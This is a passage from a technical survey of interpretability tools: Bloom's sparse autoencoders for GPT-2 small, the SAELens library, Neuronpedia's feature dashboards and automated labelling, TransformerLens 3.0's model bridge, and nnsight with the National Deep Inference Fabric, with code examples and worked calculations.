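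Bloom released a set of twelve SAEs in February 2024, one for the residual stream entering each layer of GPT-2 small. They use the L1 penalty, and he trained each on 300 million tokens of web text. In Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, he puts their size at about 25,000 features, or 32 times the width of the stream. The exact number is 768 × 32 = 24,576, which is also the figure in Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the page for the first SAE in the set. Each SAE has

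- 768 × 24,576 = 18,874,368 encoder weights
- the same number of decoder weights
- 24,576 encoder biases and 768 decoder biases

for a total of 37,774,080 parameters. All twelve together have about 453 million, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small itself, and 294,912 features. Not all of these features work. By the percentages in Bloom's post, about 277,000 are alive.

| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Features alive | Prediction loss |
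|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

The prediction loss is GPT-2's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. The unmodified model's loss is about 3.3. In layer 11, the SAE explains 93% of the variance, but using its reconstruction increases the loss by 0.27. This multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token by exp(−0.27) ≈ 0.76, reducing it by about a quarter. The post's summary lists only 5 active features per token for the first layer, but its table lists 12.24.

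The layers aren't quite comparable, because Bloom used the same penalty strength for all of them. If a layer's activations are twice as large, the squared error grows fourfold but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty has less effect on sparsity there. Activations grow from layer to layer, which may explain part of the rise in L0. Bloom credits Georg Lang with this observation.

A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 features on a billion tokens. The new ones took about three hours each. He attributed the speedup to slowly increasing the learning rate at the start, setting the decoder bias to a typical activation before training, and using ghost gradients, an additional loss that trains dead features to reduce the remaining error.

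Within a day, a reader found a mistake in the code for ghost gradients. It computed exp(ReLU(z)) for dead features instead of exp(z). Since z is negative for these features, ReLU returned zero, the exponential was always 1, and no gradient reached the encoder. Bloom ran further experiments and reported that the SAEs were still quite good. The error had gone unnoticed because he had also halved the number of features, and a smaller dictionary has fewer dead ones. SAELens has since dropped both ghost gradients and the special starting value for the decoder bias.

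### From one researcher's code to a shared library

Bloom published the training code with the SAEs, but called it "pretty crazy right now". The code became an installable package on 6 April 2024, according to the release list in piwheels' *sae-lens*. In an early README, PyPI's *SAE Lens*, Bloom wrote of his tests, "I have no idea whether they are currently working!" He expected the library to be useful mainly because it would let people with little expertise train SAEs.

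TransformerLens briefly had SAE code too. Contributors added it in April 2024, including a class called `HookedSAETransformer`. Bryce Meyer, who had just taken over as main maintainer, removed it shortly before version 2.0. Meyer's release notes, *TransformerLens 2.0*, direct its users to SAELens but don't explain the decision. `HookedSAETransformer` is now part of SAELens, where it builds on TransformerLens, so TransformerLens itself no longer needs updating when SAE methods change.

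SAELens went from version 1.0 to 5.0 between April and November 2024, and a new first digit normally means that old code may stop working. By 2025 it had so many options that its maintainers found them "confusing and daunting" for new users. Version 6, released in July 2025, gives each kind of SAE its own class with only the settings that apply to it. It also separates the training loop from the language model, so the loop now accepts any source of activation vectors. The documentation shows how to train an SAE on an image classifier.

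In their guide to version 6, the maintainers assume that most users only want to load an SAE that somebody else has trained. SAELens has a registry for this, which maps short names to files on Hugging Face. Bloom's set is named `gpt2-small-res-jb`, and `SAE.from_pretrained` needs only that name and a layer's hook point to load an SAE from it. The registry also includes SAEs made with other software, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, because SAELens can convert their files to its own format.

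SAELens can also load an SAE that isn't in its registry if the creator saved it in SAELens' format. For example, the same function loads the SAEs in *olmo-3-7b-think-saes* on Hugging Face, which are for the open language model OLMo 3. The SAE for layer 31 has 163,840 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its two matrices alone contain 1.3 billion parameters.

Researchers can also train SAEs with other open code. For *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) adapted their training algorithms from dictionary_learning, a library by Samuel Marks and colleagues. SAELens' developers later aligned their own Matryoshka code with that library's version. The non-profit EleutherAI offers sparsify, a deliberately simple program for training TopK SAEs on Hugging Face models. It differs from SAELens most clearly in scope, since SAELens offers more variants and settings,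 as well as the registry and tools for using the finished SAE inside a model. According to a copy of sparsify's README on GitHub, it also differs in never storing activations on disk, though storing them is optional in SAELens.

### Putting an SAE back into a model

`HookedSAETransformer` inserts an SAE at the hook point where it was trained. The SAE's features then become a hook point of their own, and a researcher can cache, patch or remove one of them much like an attention head. This code switches off feature 1,000 in a Gemma Scope SAE:

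```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gemma-2-2b")
collection = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
layer = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(collection, layer)
sae.use_error_term = True

def switch_off(features, hook):
    features[:, :, 1000] = 0
    return features

logits = model.run_with_hooks_with_saes(
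    "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to",
    saes=[sae],
    fwd_hooks=[
        ("blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post", switch_off)
    ],
)
```

The line with `use_error_term` is important. Without it, the model continues with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and its output changes even if the researcher leaves every feature alone. With it, SAELens adds back the error x − x̂, where x is the original activation and x̂ its reconstruction. If feature i has the activation fᵢ and the direction dᵢ, switching it off gives

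x′ = (x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x − fᵢdᵢ.

Removing that one feature is the only change. The disadvantage is that everything the SAE failed to capture still passes through the error term, where the features can't explain it.

The function `from_pretrained_no_processing` skips HookedTransformer's default changes to the weights. The maintainers warn in SAELens' *Usage Guide* that those changes may break an SAE, since most SAEs were trained on the original activations.

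A loaded SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module, so it also works without TransformerLens. A researcher can extract activations with a PyTorch hook or with nnsight and pass them to `sae.encode`. Hugging Face and TransformerLens name activations differently, so an SAE for `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` needs the output of layer 7 in the Hugging Face model.

The guide's example for nnsight removes the ten strongest features at each position and writes the decoded result back into the model. It leaves out the error term, x − x̂, so the change in the output reflects both the removed features and the imperfect reconstruction. Adding the error term to the decoded result would isolate the effect of removing the features.

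### Synthetic data and matching pursuit

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, which makes it hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. SynthSAEBench, an extension of SAELens, generates artificial activations from features that the researcher knows in advance. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Each tree has four levels, with 1, 4, 16 and 64 features. To create one activation, the program selects the active features (34 on average), gives each a strength and adds up their directions.

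Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features on this data, deliberately fewer than the data has, because they assume that real models also have more features than any SAE. One run takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 graphics card. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best even though their reconstructions were poor, and no variant found the features perfectly. The data satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by design, so failing the test is more informative than doing well on it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), other researchers report training 35 SAEs on the data to check common benchmarks.

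SAELens can also train matching-pursuit SAEs, which Costa and colleagues designed to capture hierarchies of concepts (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025). An ordinary encoder computes all features at once, whereas matching pursuit chooses the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder.

In the earlier example with two overlapping features, the ordinary encoder left a squared error of 0.25. Matching pursuit first picks d₁ with strength 0.5 and then d₂ with strength 0.75, which reduces the error to 0.19. If a third step returns to d₁, the error falls to 0.05.

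Each search step takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, found that training without a limit on the number of search steps could take more than 100 hours, compared with about two for a comparable ordinary SAE. He recommends a fixed number of steps, which requires setting `stop_on_duplicate_support` to false. The SAELens training guide sets it to true, which would let the search end early.

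On Google's Gemma 2 2B model, Chanin's matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. They did worse at isolating known concepts in single features or small groups of features, and showed more feature absorption, which the design was supposed to reduce. He trained only a few and doesn't claim the comparison is rigorous, but the results on synthetic data were similar. Matching pursuit improved reconstruction there without learning the true features, because it exploited the overlap between their directions.

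## What does Neuronpedia add to a trained set of features?

A trained SAE is a file of numbers that doesn't name its features or show which texts activate them. To find out, a researcher has to run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations. Neuronpedia stores these results and publishes a page, or dashboard, for every feature. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes tools with "no setup and no GPU".

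### One feature page

Feature 1,430 belongs to an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The SAE, part of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection, reads the residual stream after layer 53 and has about 262,000 features. According to Neuronpedia, the data for its dashboards come from 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each (about 122 million tokens), taken from two public collections of conversations with AI assistants.

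The main part of a dashboard is a list of the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The language model processes all the prompts, the SAE's encoder computes the feature's activation at every token, and the software keeps the texts with the highest values. A user then looks for what these texts have in common. This can mislead, because the list leaves out texts that activate the feature only weakly. A feature that responds strongly to web addresses and weakly to all sorts of abbreviations would look like it responds only to web addresses.

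The activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. For feature 1,430 it is 0.005%, or one token in 20,000, which is about 6,100 tokens in the sample. The feature therefore responds to something rare and isn't one of the dense features that usually resist interpretation. The sample size also matters. Another Neuronpedia page shows a feature with a density of 0.003%, measured on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, so anything a reader learns from the texts on that page comes from only about 94 active tokens.

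Two further lists show the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. They require no text, only weights. If dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and u_t the column of the unembedding matrix for token t, the score is

sₜ = dᵢ · uₜ.

This is direct logit attribution applied to a feature. The feature with 94 active tokens has an unusually clear list. Its ten most promoted tokens are all forms of "dashboard" or "dash", led by " Dashboard" at 2.17. Its most suppressed token is at only −0.36, and "wine" is at −0.32. Adding the feature's direction to the final, normalised stream with a strength of 1 multiplies the odds of " Dashboard" against "wine" by exp(2.17 + 0.32) ≈ 12.

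Feature 1,430 is harder to interpret. Its most promoted tokens include "HAI", "ui" and "MongoClient", with scores of 0.45 or less. The suppressed tokens are more consistent. Nearly all are versions of the letter J, including an Arabic and a Hindi one, with scores as low as −0.68. The scores come from direct logit attribution, which leaves out indirect effects, so the lists for a feature in an early layer can look like noise even if the feature has a definite function.

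Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the label at the top of the page, "URLs starting with `://www`". The label has no obvious connection with the letter J. It could still be correct, because it describes the texts that activate the feature, while the J tokens reflect the feature's effect on the output, but a careful user would want to test it.

Users can test a feature by typing a sentence into a field on its page. A server runs the model and the SAE on the sentence, and the page shows the feature's activation at each token. For feature 1,430, a reasonable test would include addresses with and without "www" and sentences that only mention websites. Users can also test which of two labels fits a feature better. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, which lists recent labels, has two for one feature of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-5 mini described the feature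 as responding to numeric percentages, especially in finance, while GPT-5 described it as responding to fixed-rate securities and calculations about them. If the feature fires on "turnout rose by 5%", GPT-5's label is too narrow.

Steering tests what the feature does to the output. The server adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes,

x′ = x + αdᵢ,

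and the user compares the result with the model's normal answer. On Neuronpedia, users can set the strength α, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. Steering includes the indirect effects that the token lists leave out. If the strongest natural activation of a feature is 50, though, a strength of 500 puts the model in a state that no ordinary text produces, and strange output is then weak evidence about the feature's normal role.

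A feature's dashboard also lists features whose directions have a high cosine similarity with its own, which helps users find near-duplicates. Users can comment on the feature, add it to a list, or write their own label for it.

### How a language model writes a label

Language models write most of the labels because 262,000 dashboards are too many for people to read. The oldest labelling method on the site comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, whose code Lin adapted to newer models. The labelling model receives texts that strongly activated the feature, as a list of tokens with the activation next to each, and completes a sentence about what the feature responds to.

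Neuronpedia has since added methods of its own. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is an attempt to replicate the labelling that Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. A more general method, which produced the label of feature 1,430, gives the labelling model less guidance and relies more on its intelligence. According to Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the model receives

- the 24 tokens around each activation peak
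- the token at the peak itself
- the ten tokens that the feature promotes most.

One failed label shows more of the procedure. For a feature in layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote out its reasoning instead of an answer, and the site stored the whole text, which breaks off mid-thought. The model had a list of peak tokens (" locked" four times, "time" twice, and "Lookout", "alan", "something" and "DIAG"), a list of the tokens that followed them, and the promoted tokens, which were mostly fragments in other scripts. Its instructions called for 3 to 20 words and ruled out phrases such as "words related to". The model tried several patterns, including a word followed by an expected continuation, and rejected "declaration" as too abstract. The feature may have no short description.

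Different models can label the same feature, and a user can request a new label from the feature's page. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini both gave feature 12,526 in layer 6 of Bloom's GPT-2 set labels about neurons. For feature 496 in layer 9, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave "internet links or technical terms", while GPT-4o mini gave "references to technical specifications and product details", which leaves out links. Agreement between two models is mildly reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation if they have seen the same texts.

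### How a model scores a label

OpenAI's answer to this problem was simulation scoring. A second model, the simulator, receives the label and a text, but not the feature's activations. It predicts from the label alone how active the feature should be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions pₜ and the real activations aₜ:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²),

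where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 that there is no linear relation.

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 6 and 2 on the words "the old Jedi knight". A simulator given the label "Star Wars" might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is then r = 0.94, even though the predicted 10 is well above the real 6, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A simulator given the label "warriors" might predict 0, 0, 10 and 10, which lowers r to 0.82.

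The score depends heavily on the choice of texts. EleutherAI points out that the method favours recall (the share of the feature's real activations that a label predicts) over precision (the share of the label's predictions that are right). Suppose a feature responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts. A simulator given the broad label "the word stop" can mark every "stop" and still get a high score, because a test made up of the feature's strongest texts contains few sentences where "stop" occurs and the feature is inactive.

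EleutherAI therefore also tried detection, in which a model only decides whether a whole passage contains the feature. This task is easier and needs less text per example, so a smaller, cheaper model can check many more passages, including ones where the feature is inactive. If five of ten passages contain the feature and a broad label leads the model to pick nine, including all five, recall is perfect but precision is only 5/9.

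Many users will see labels that haven't had such a check. The label for feature 1,430 has no score, and neither do the two labels for feature 496. A later section covers how far readers can trust them.

### Search, API and downloads

Labels let users search for features by meaning. Software converts the query and the labels into vectors that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, so a search for "cat" can also find a feature labelled "felines". Because the search relies on labels, a feature with a wrong label will not appear where it should. The search can also return several features with almost the same label. In one SAE for GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, models labelled three different features as responding to the marker that opens a text.

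Users can also search for features by entering a sentence. The server runs it through the model and the SAEs, and the site ranks the features by their activation. On Bloom's GPT-2 set, this search covers all twelve layers, and the user can restrict the results to one layer or rank them by their activation on particular tokens. A researcher who starts from a behaviour, such as GPT-2's answer to the John and Mary sentence, can get a list of candidate features without guessing their labels. According to Neuronpedia, the two kinds of search cover 50 million vectors.

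Programs can use the same functions through Neuronpedia's API, an interface that returns data instead of web pages. Neuronpedia has offered the API since March 2024 and describes it as the first for interpretability. To get the contents of a single feature as structured text, a user inserts `/api/feature/` into the address of the feature's page, right after the site's name. There are also packages for Python and TypeScript, which Neuronpedia used in November 2025 to offer early access to Llama 3.3 70B, then the largest model on the site, with an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire.

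A researcher who wants to analyse every feature in an SAE is better off with a bulk export than with hundreds of thousands of requests. At the open-source release, the public data contained more than 60 million features and similar entries, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activation records, or about 50 records per feature. According to Lin, someone who invents a new kind of SAE can also contribute data by exporting its activations and labels with the project's tools. After Neuronpedia adds them to the shared storage, other people can import them into their own copies of the site.

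### Which computer does the work?

Neuronpedia consists of several programs that can run separately. A web application displays the pages, a database holds the stored texts, scores and labels, and inference servers run the language models. Opening a dashboard only requires a database lookup. A live test, a search by text or a new steering experiment takes much more computing resources because it needs an inference server with the right model loaded.

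Neuronpedia can therefore publish dashboards for a model that it doesn't run. For example, its page for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lets users browse features, but in place of the text search it has a notice that inference isn't enabled and a button to request it. Users can read the evidence for a label there, but they can't test the label on new text.

Anyone can host a private copy of Neuronpedia and load their own SAEs into it. Lin explains that the parts are interchangeable as long as they follow the same specification for requests and replies, so a group could keep Neuronpedia's pages and connect them to its own inference system. According to the copy of the project's README on ecosyste.ms, a local installation can use only one inference server at a time, and search by meaning requires an OpenAI API key. The public site now runs its models on interp-engine, the project's own software.

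How much Neuronpedia saves a visitor depends on the model. For GPT-2 small, visitors mainly avoid installing software and waiting for the dashboards. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes and Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140, not counting the SAE and the activations. To rebuild feature 1,430's dashboard, a researcher would have to rent or own suitable graphics cards and run the 122 million tokens again, whereas a visitor can open the existing page in a browser.

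The other advantage is that each feature has a fixed address, made up of the model, the SAE and the feature's number. An author who claims that a feature responds to web addresses can link to it or embed its dashboard in an article. A sceptical reader can then look at the texts on the dashboard and, where inference is available, try counterexamples. The site also saves searches and steering results, so a reader who opens a shared link sees the same output, and according to Neuronpedia, the server doesn't have to compute it again. This makes a claim easy to inspect but doesn't replicate the work behind it, since everyone who follows the link sees the same SAE and the same selection of texts.

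### From a neuron game to five terabytes

Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the 2023 version of the site around the neurons of GPT-2 small, with informal advice from William Saunders. He used data from OpenAI's Superalignment team and added Neuroscope, Nanda's collection of texts that activate neurons most strongly. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain the neurons, but Lin wrote in a discussion on the funding site Manifund that these explanations "aren't great", which was why he wanted people to try.

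The game had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at a neuron's activating texts and proposed an explanation, which OpenAI's simulator scored. Lin hoped to use the results to train models that would explain neurons better. In his later account, players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. (An earlier progress report on Manifund has about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 verifications by other players.)

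The comparison with GPT-4 is encouraging but has weaknesses. The game scored explanations on the known texts that activated the neuron most, so an overly broad explanation could win, and Lin acknowledged that it didn't rescore old explanations when somebody found a text with a higher activation. Players could also choose neurons that looked easy. Even if each of the 10,000 explanations had been for a different neuron, they would have covered only 27% of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons.

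By then there were also doubts about whether single neurons were the right thing to explain, and Lin called adapting to other units a high priority. Bloom's SAEs gave him the opportunity to do this in early 2024. The result was about 295,000 dashboards, one for each feature. Their format followed dashboards that Anthropic had published and that Callum McDougall, then an independent researcher, had reproduced in open code. Lin dropped the game, which could hardly have kept up with this many features.

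Lin opened the code partly because each new collaboration had needed his own engineering time. Adding AxBench, a Stanford benchmark for steering methods, for example, required a way to search "concepts" that weren't SAE features. Lin spent two months preparing the code for outsiders. Researchers could then write the technical part of such additions themselves, although he expected to keep doing most of the work in the near term.

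At the release in March 2025, Neuronpedia had more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models. By late November 2026, it had over five terabytes, and its home page listed 43 models. The site had also expanded beyond SAEs to include attribution graphs and more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. Several of the newer tools came from collaborations with laboratories.

In November 2026 the site returned to neurons. Its latest post announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations, though Neuronpedia's introduction puts the number of models at ten. The explanations cover at most about 15% of the neurons. Language models presumably wrote most of them, since one person writing an explanation a minute would need two and a half years of nonstop work. The same post introduced *ICA Lens*, a toolkit by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues that looks for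 meaningful directions using independent component analysis, a statistical method that takes much less compute than training a large SAE.

Interest in neurons had also revived elsewhere. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly. He found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports both figures, along with Nanda's objection that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

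Researchers may disagree partly because they look at different evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The texts that activate it seem to have nothing in common, and an automated description based on them doesn't mention the name. OpenAI's labelling method, which uses only tokens and activations, could easily miss it too. A user who also checked which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses would have a better chance of noticing "John".

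## Can the tools keep up with new and very large models?

GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, but hardly anyone still uses it outside research. To measure how far interpretability research lagged behind the available models, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a survey of the field. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% worked on models that score below 40%, although much stronger ones were free to download.

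Very large models are hard to support partly because they need so much memory. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so loading them onto 80-gigabyte graphics cards takes at least eleven cards, even before the model processes any text. Architectures also keep changing, and a library has to locate the queries, neurons and residual stream in each new model.

### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

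TransformerLens's original HookedTransformer rewrites every model in a common form, so somebody has to adapt each new architecture by hand. Larson (2026), in the announcement *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the "single biggest pain point" of the first two versions. At the time of version 2.0, the library covered roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others were piling up.

A rewritten model can also differ slightly from the original even when the mathematics is the same, because two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can round differently. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Overlooking a detail of the architecture is worse, because the rewritten model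 may still write fluent text while computing something different from the published model.

Wrapping avoids both problems because it leaves the original code in place, and the library benefits from any optimisation in that code. But the library also depends on code that other people change, which led to silent bugs after version 4.54 of *transformers*.

### TransformerLens 3.0

In version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, TransformerLens switched from rewriting models to wrapping Hugging Face's code. Its TransformerBridge class uses an architecture adapter to map the original modules to a small set of standard parts, namely embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and blocks. For example, GPT-2's `model.transformer.h` and Llama's `model.model.layers` both become `blocks`. The library then adds hook points with uniform names to the standard parts, `hook_in` for a part's input and `hook_out`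 for its output.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("John gave a drink to")

stream = cache["blocks.8.hook_in"]          # was blocks.8.hook_resid_pre
queries = cache["blocks.8.attn.q.hook_out"]
```

The old names still work as aliases, but Larson warns that version 4 may drop them. The next major version will remove HookedTransformer, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

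At launch the bridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. One adapter can cover many models because most models on Hugging Face are different sizes or fine-tuned versions of a few designs. A supported model may not have been tested, though. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model, and a public table shows which models have passed end to end.

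The change most likely to catch out existing users is that the bridge leaves the weights as they are, whereas HookedTransformer folded and centred them by default. This suits most sparse autoencoders but can cause errors in direct logit attribution, because the unembedding no longer includes the learned scale of the last normalisation. In the earlier folding example, the model computes 4, but a researcher who multiplies the normalised vector (1, −1) by the unfolded column (3, 4) gets −1, which has the wrong sign. Calling `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing.

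TransformerLens 3.0 was at first worse than the previous version at handling very large models, because it couldn't split a model across several graphics cards and had no tested way to load a quantized model, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 280 gigabytes at the bridge's default of 32 bits per parameter, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on one large card. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, the old class already had experimental support for several cards in version 2.14, and version 2.15 improved its compatibility with Llama 3.3 70B.

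Later 3.x releases have filled most of this gap. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the reference for the class, now lists `n_devices` for splitting a model over a number of cards and `max_memory` for limiting how much each card holds. Users load a quantized model with Hugging Face's software and pass it to the bridge. TransformerLens' migration guide still listed `n_devices` as removed after it had reappeared in the reference, so the guide isn't reliable on this point.

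The bridge has other limits because it wraps Hugging Face's code. HookedTransformer could start a run in the middle of the model, which saves time when an experiment only changes late layers. The bridge can't, because Hugging Face's code runs the loop over the layers. The bridge can stop a run early by deliberately raising an error at the chosen layer and catching it. It doesn't offer separate query, key and value inputs for DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models, which use a compressed form of attention. ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm described earlier, relies on those inputs to patch single edges.

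The bridge also still involves some rewriting, since it recomputes part of the attention calculation to expose values inside it. One such reconstruction contained a mistake, according to the project's history in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys, and the code did not apply the setting that determines which numbers form a pair. In a component test, the results differed from the original by about 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 uses the affected setting by default.

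### Letting Claude write the adapters

Each new architecture still needs an adapter, and Larson wants to automate writing them. In the April announcement, he described a tool in progress that would use Anthropic's model Claude to draft the foundation of an adapter from a model's Hugging Face architecture ID. A contributor would then finish the adapter.

By the summer, the repository had instructions for coding agents and a large contribution that lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author. The contribution adds about a dozen architectures, from OpenAI's first GPT to recent mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. Some of the fixes show how closely an adapter has to follow the original model's code. For example, GPT-1's code joins two lists and crashes if a wrapped attention layer returns a tuple, so its adapter returns a list.

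According to the testing notes, the bridge's logits for MiniMax-M2 exactly matched the original's on a tiny model with random weights. The real M2 models have more than 100 billion parameters, and the registry lists them as still needing verification on bigger hardware. The tiny model is a good test of whether the adapter connects the right parts, but it can't reveal problems that arise only when a model runs on several cards.

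Nanda's library, TransformerLens, is also beginning to support models that aren't transformers. Its README describes experimental adapters for Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens. For Mamba-2, a function computes the equivalent attention matrix, which researchers can compare with a transformer's attention patterns.

### nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

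The developers of nnsight chose wrapping from the start. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the library works locally with any PyTorch model and can compute gradients with respect to intermediate values. Its more distinctive idea is to separate writing an experiment from running it. This example, adapted from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, sets three neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to 10:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

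lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

With this change the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". nnsight first records the two lines inside the `with` block as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. Connections called getters carry activations out of the model into the experiment, and connections called setters carry values back. When the block ends, nnsight inserts the graph into the model's computation and runs both together. Only values marked with `.save()` are available afterwards.

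The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, an activation from layer 20 can't change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. The researcher has to save the layer 20 activation in one run and insert it at layer 5 in another, as in ordinary activation patching.

With `remote=True`, nnsight can also run a recorded experiment remotely by sending its graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service built by the same group at Northeastern University that keeps large models loaded on its servers. Several people can use one copy of a model at once because each graph changes only its own run, never the stored parameters. Anthropic's Garcon let researchers run any code on the server, which made sharing unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy. The largest NDIF model in the paper is Llama 3.1 405B, which is split across many graphics cards. Researchers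 can patch it from a laptop without storing any of its 810 gigabytes.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed nnsight against TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, an older set of utilities by David Bau. They loaded three models of 1.5 to 8.5 billion parameters on a server with four H100 GPUs and patched activations on 32 sentences of the John and Mary type. TransformerLens, then still based on rewriting models, took 2.5 to 3.4 times as long as nnsight to load a model, probably because it converts the weights. On the two larger models, all four libraries' patching times were within 10% of one another. On GPT-2 XL, the smallest, TransformerLens took almost three times as long as the others, although the team calls those times comparable too. Speed is hardly a reason to prefer one of these libraries for someone who loads a model once and works with it for hours.

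NDIF makes a bigger difference. The team compared it with running nnsight on a private server, using models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time grew with model size on the private server but was negligible on NDIF, where the models were already in memory. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each patching experiment. NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

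They also tested Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some layers of a large model. Petals was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary text processing but much slower for patching, because the residual stream must travel to the user's computer to be changed and then back in the middle of the run. For 32 sentences of 15 tokens and a stream 8,192 numbers wide, that is 7.9 megabytes at two bytes per number, which takes 0.13 seconds in each direction on the test network of about 60 megabytes per second. NDIF can compute the logit difference on the server and return only 32 numbers.

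Deferred execution makes mistakes harder to find because the line that causes an error runs later, perhaps on another machine. nnsight can catch some of these errors in advance by checking the shapes of arrays with stand-in values. Remote access helps only with models whose owners permit it, so NDIF can't provide access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude on its own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a company could offer the same service for a closed model without releasing its parameters.

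nnterp deals with nnsight's naming problem. Dumas renames the modules of each architecture, so that `model.layers_output[5]` returns the same kind of array for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. Whenever a model loads, nnterp checks the shapes of the outputs, whether attention probabilities sum to one if the user has enabled them, and whether an intervention really changes the result. These checks caught the *transformers* 4.54 change on the first day. The paper counts over 50 model variants, in 16 architecture families according to its abstract and 21 according to its evaluation section. Dumas cautions that the tests are sanity checks and that subtle bugs can get past them.

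pyvene is the most specialised of these libraries. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe how researchers can share an altered model with others and give an intervention parameters of its own. Instead of choosing a direction in the residual stream by hand, for instance, the researcher can train one until changing it has the desired effect. pyvene can also run on top of nnsight, so choosing one doesn't rule out the other.

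### Why fast serving code hides activations

Companies that answer millions of requests run models with serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang instead of Hugging Face's *transformers*. These engines generate far more text on the same graphics cards. According to *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), providers can cut costs significantly by disabling features that were programmable during development, including access to activations. Engineers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, explain the obstacles to access in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

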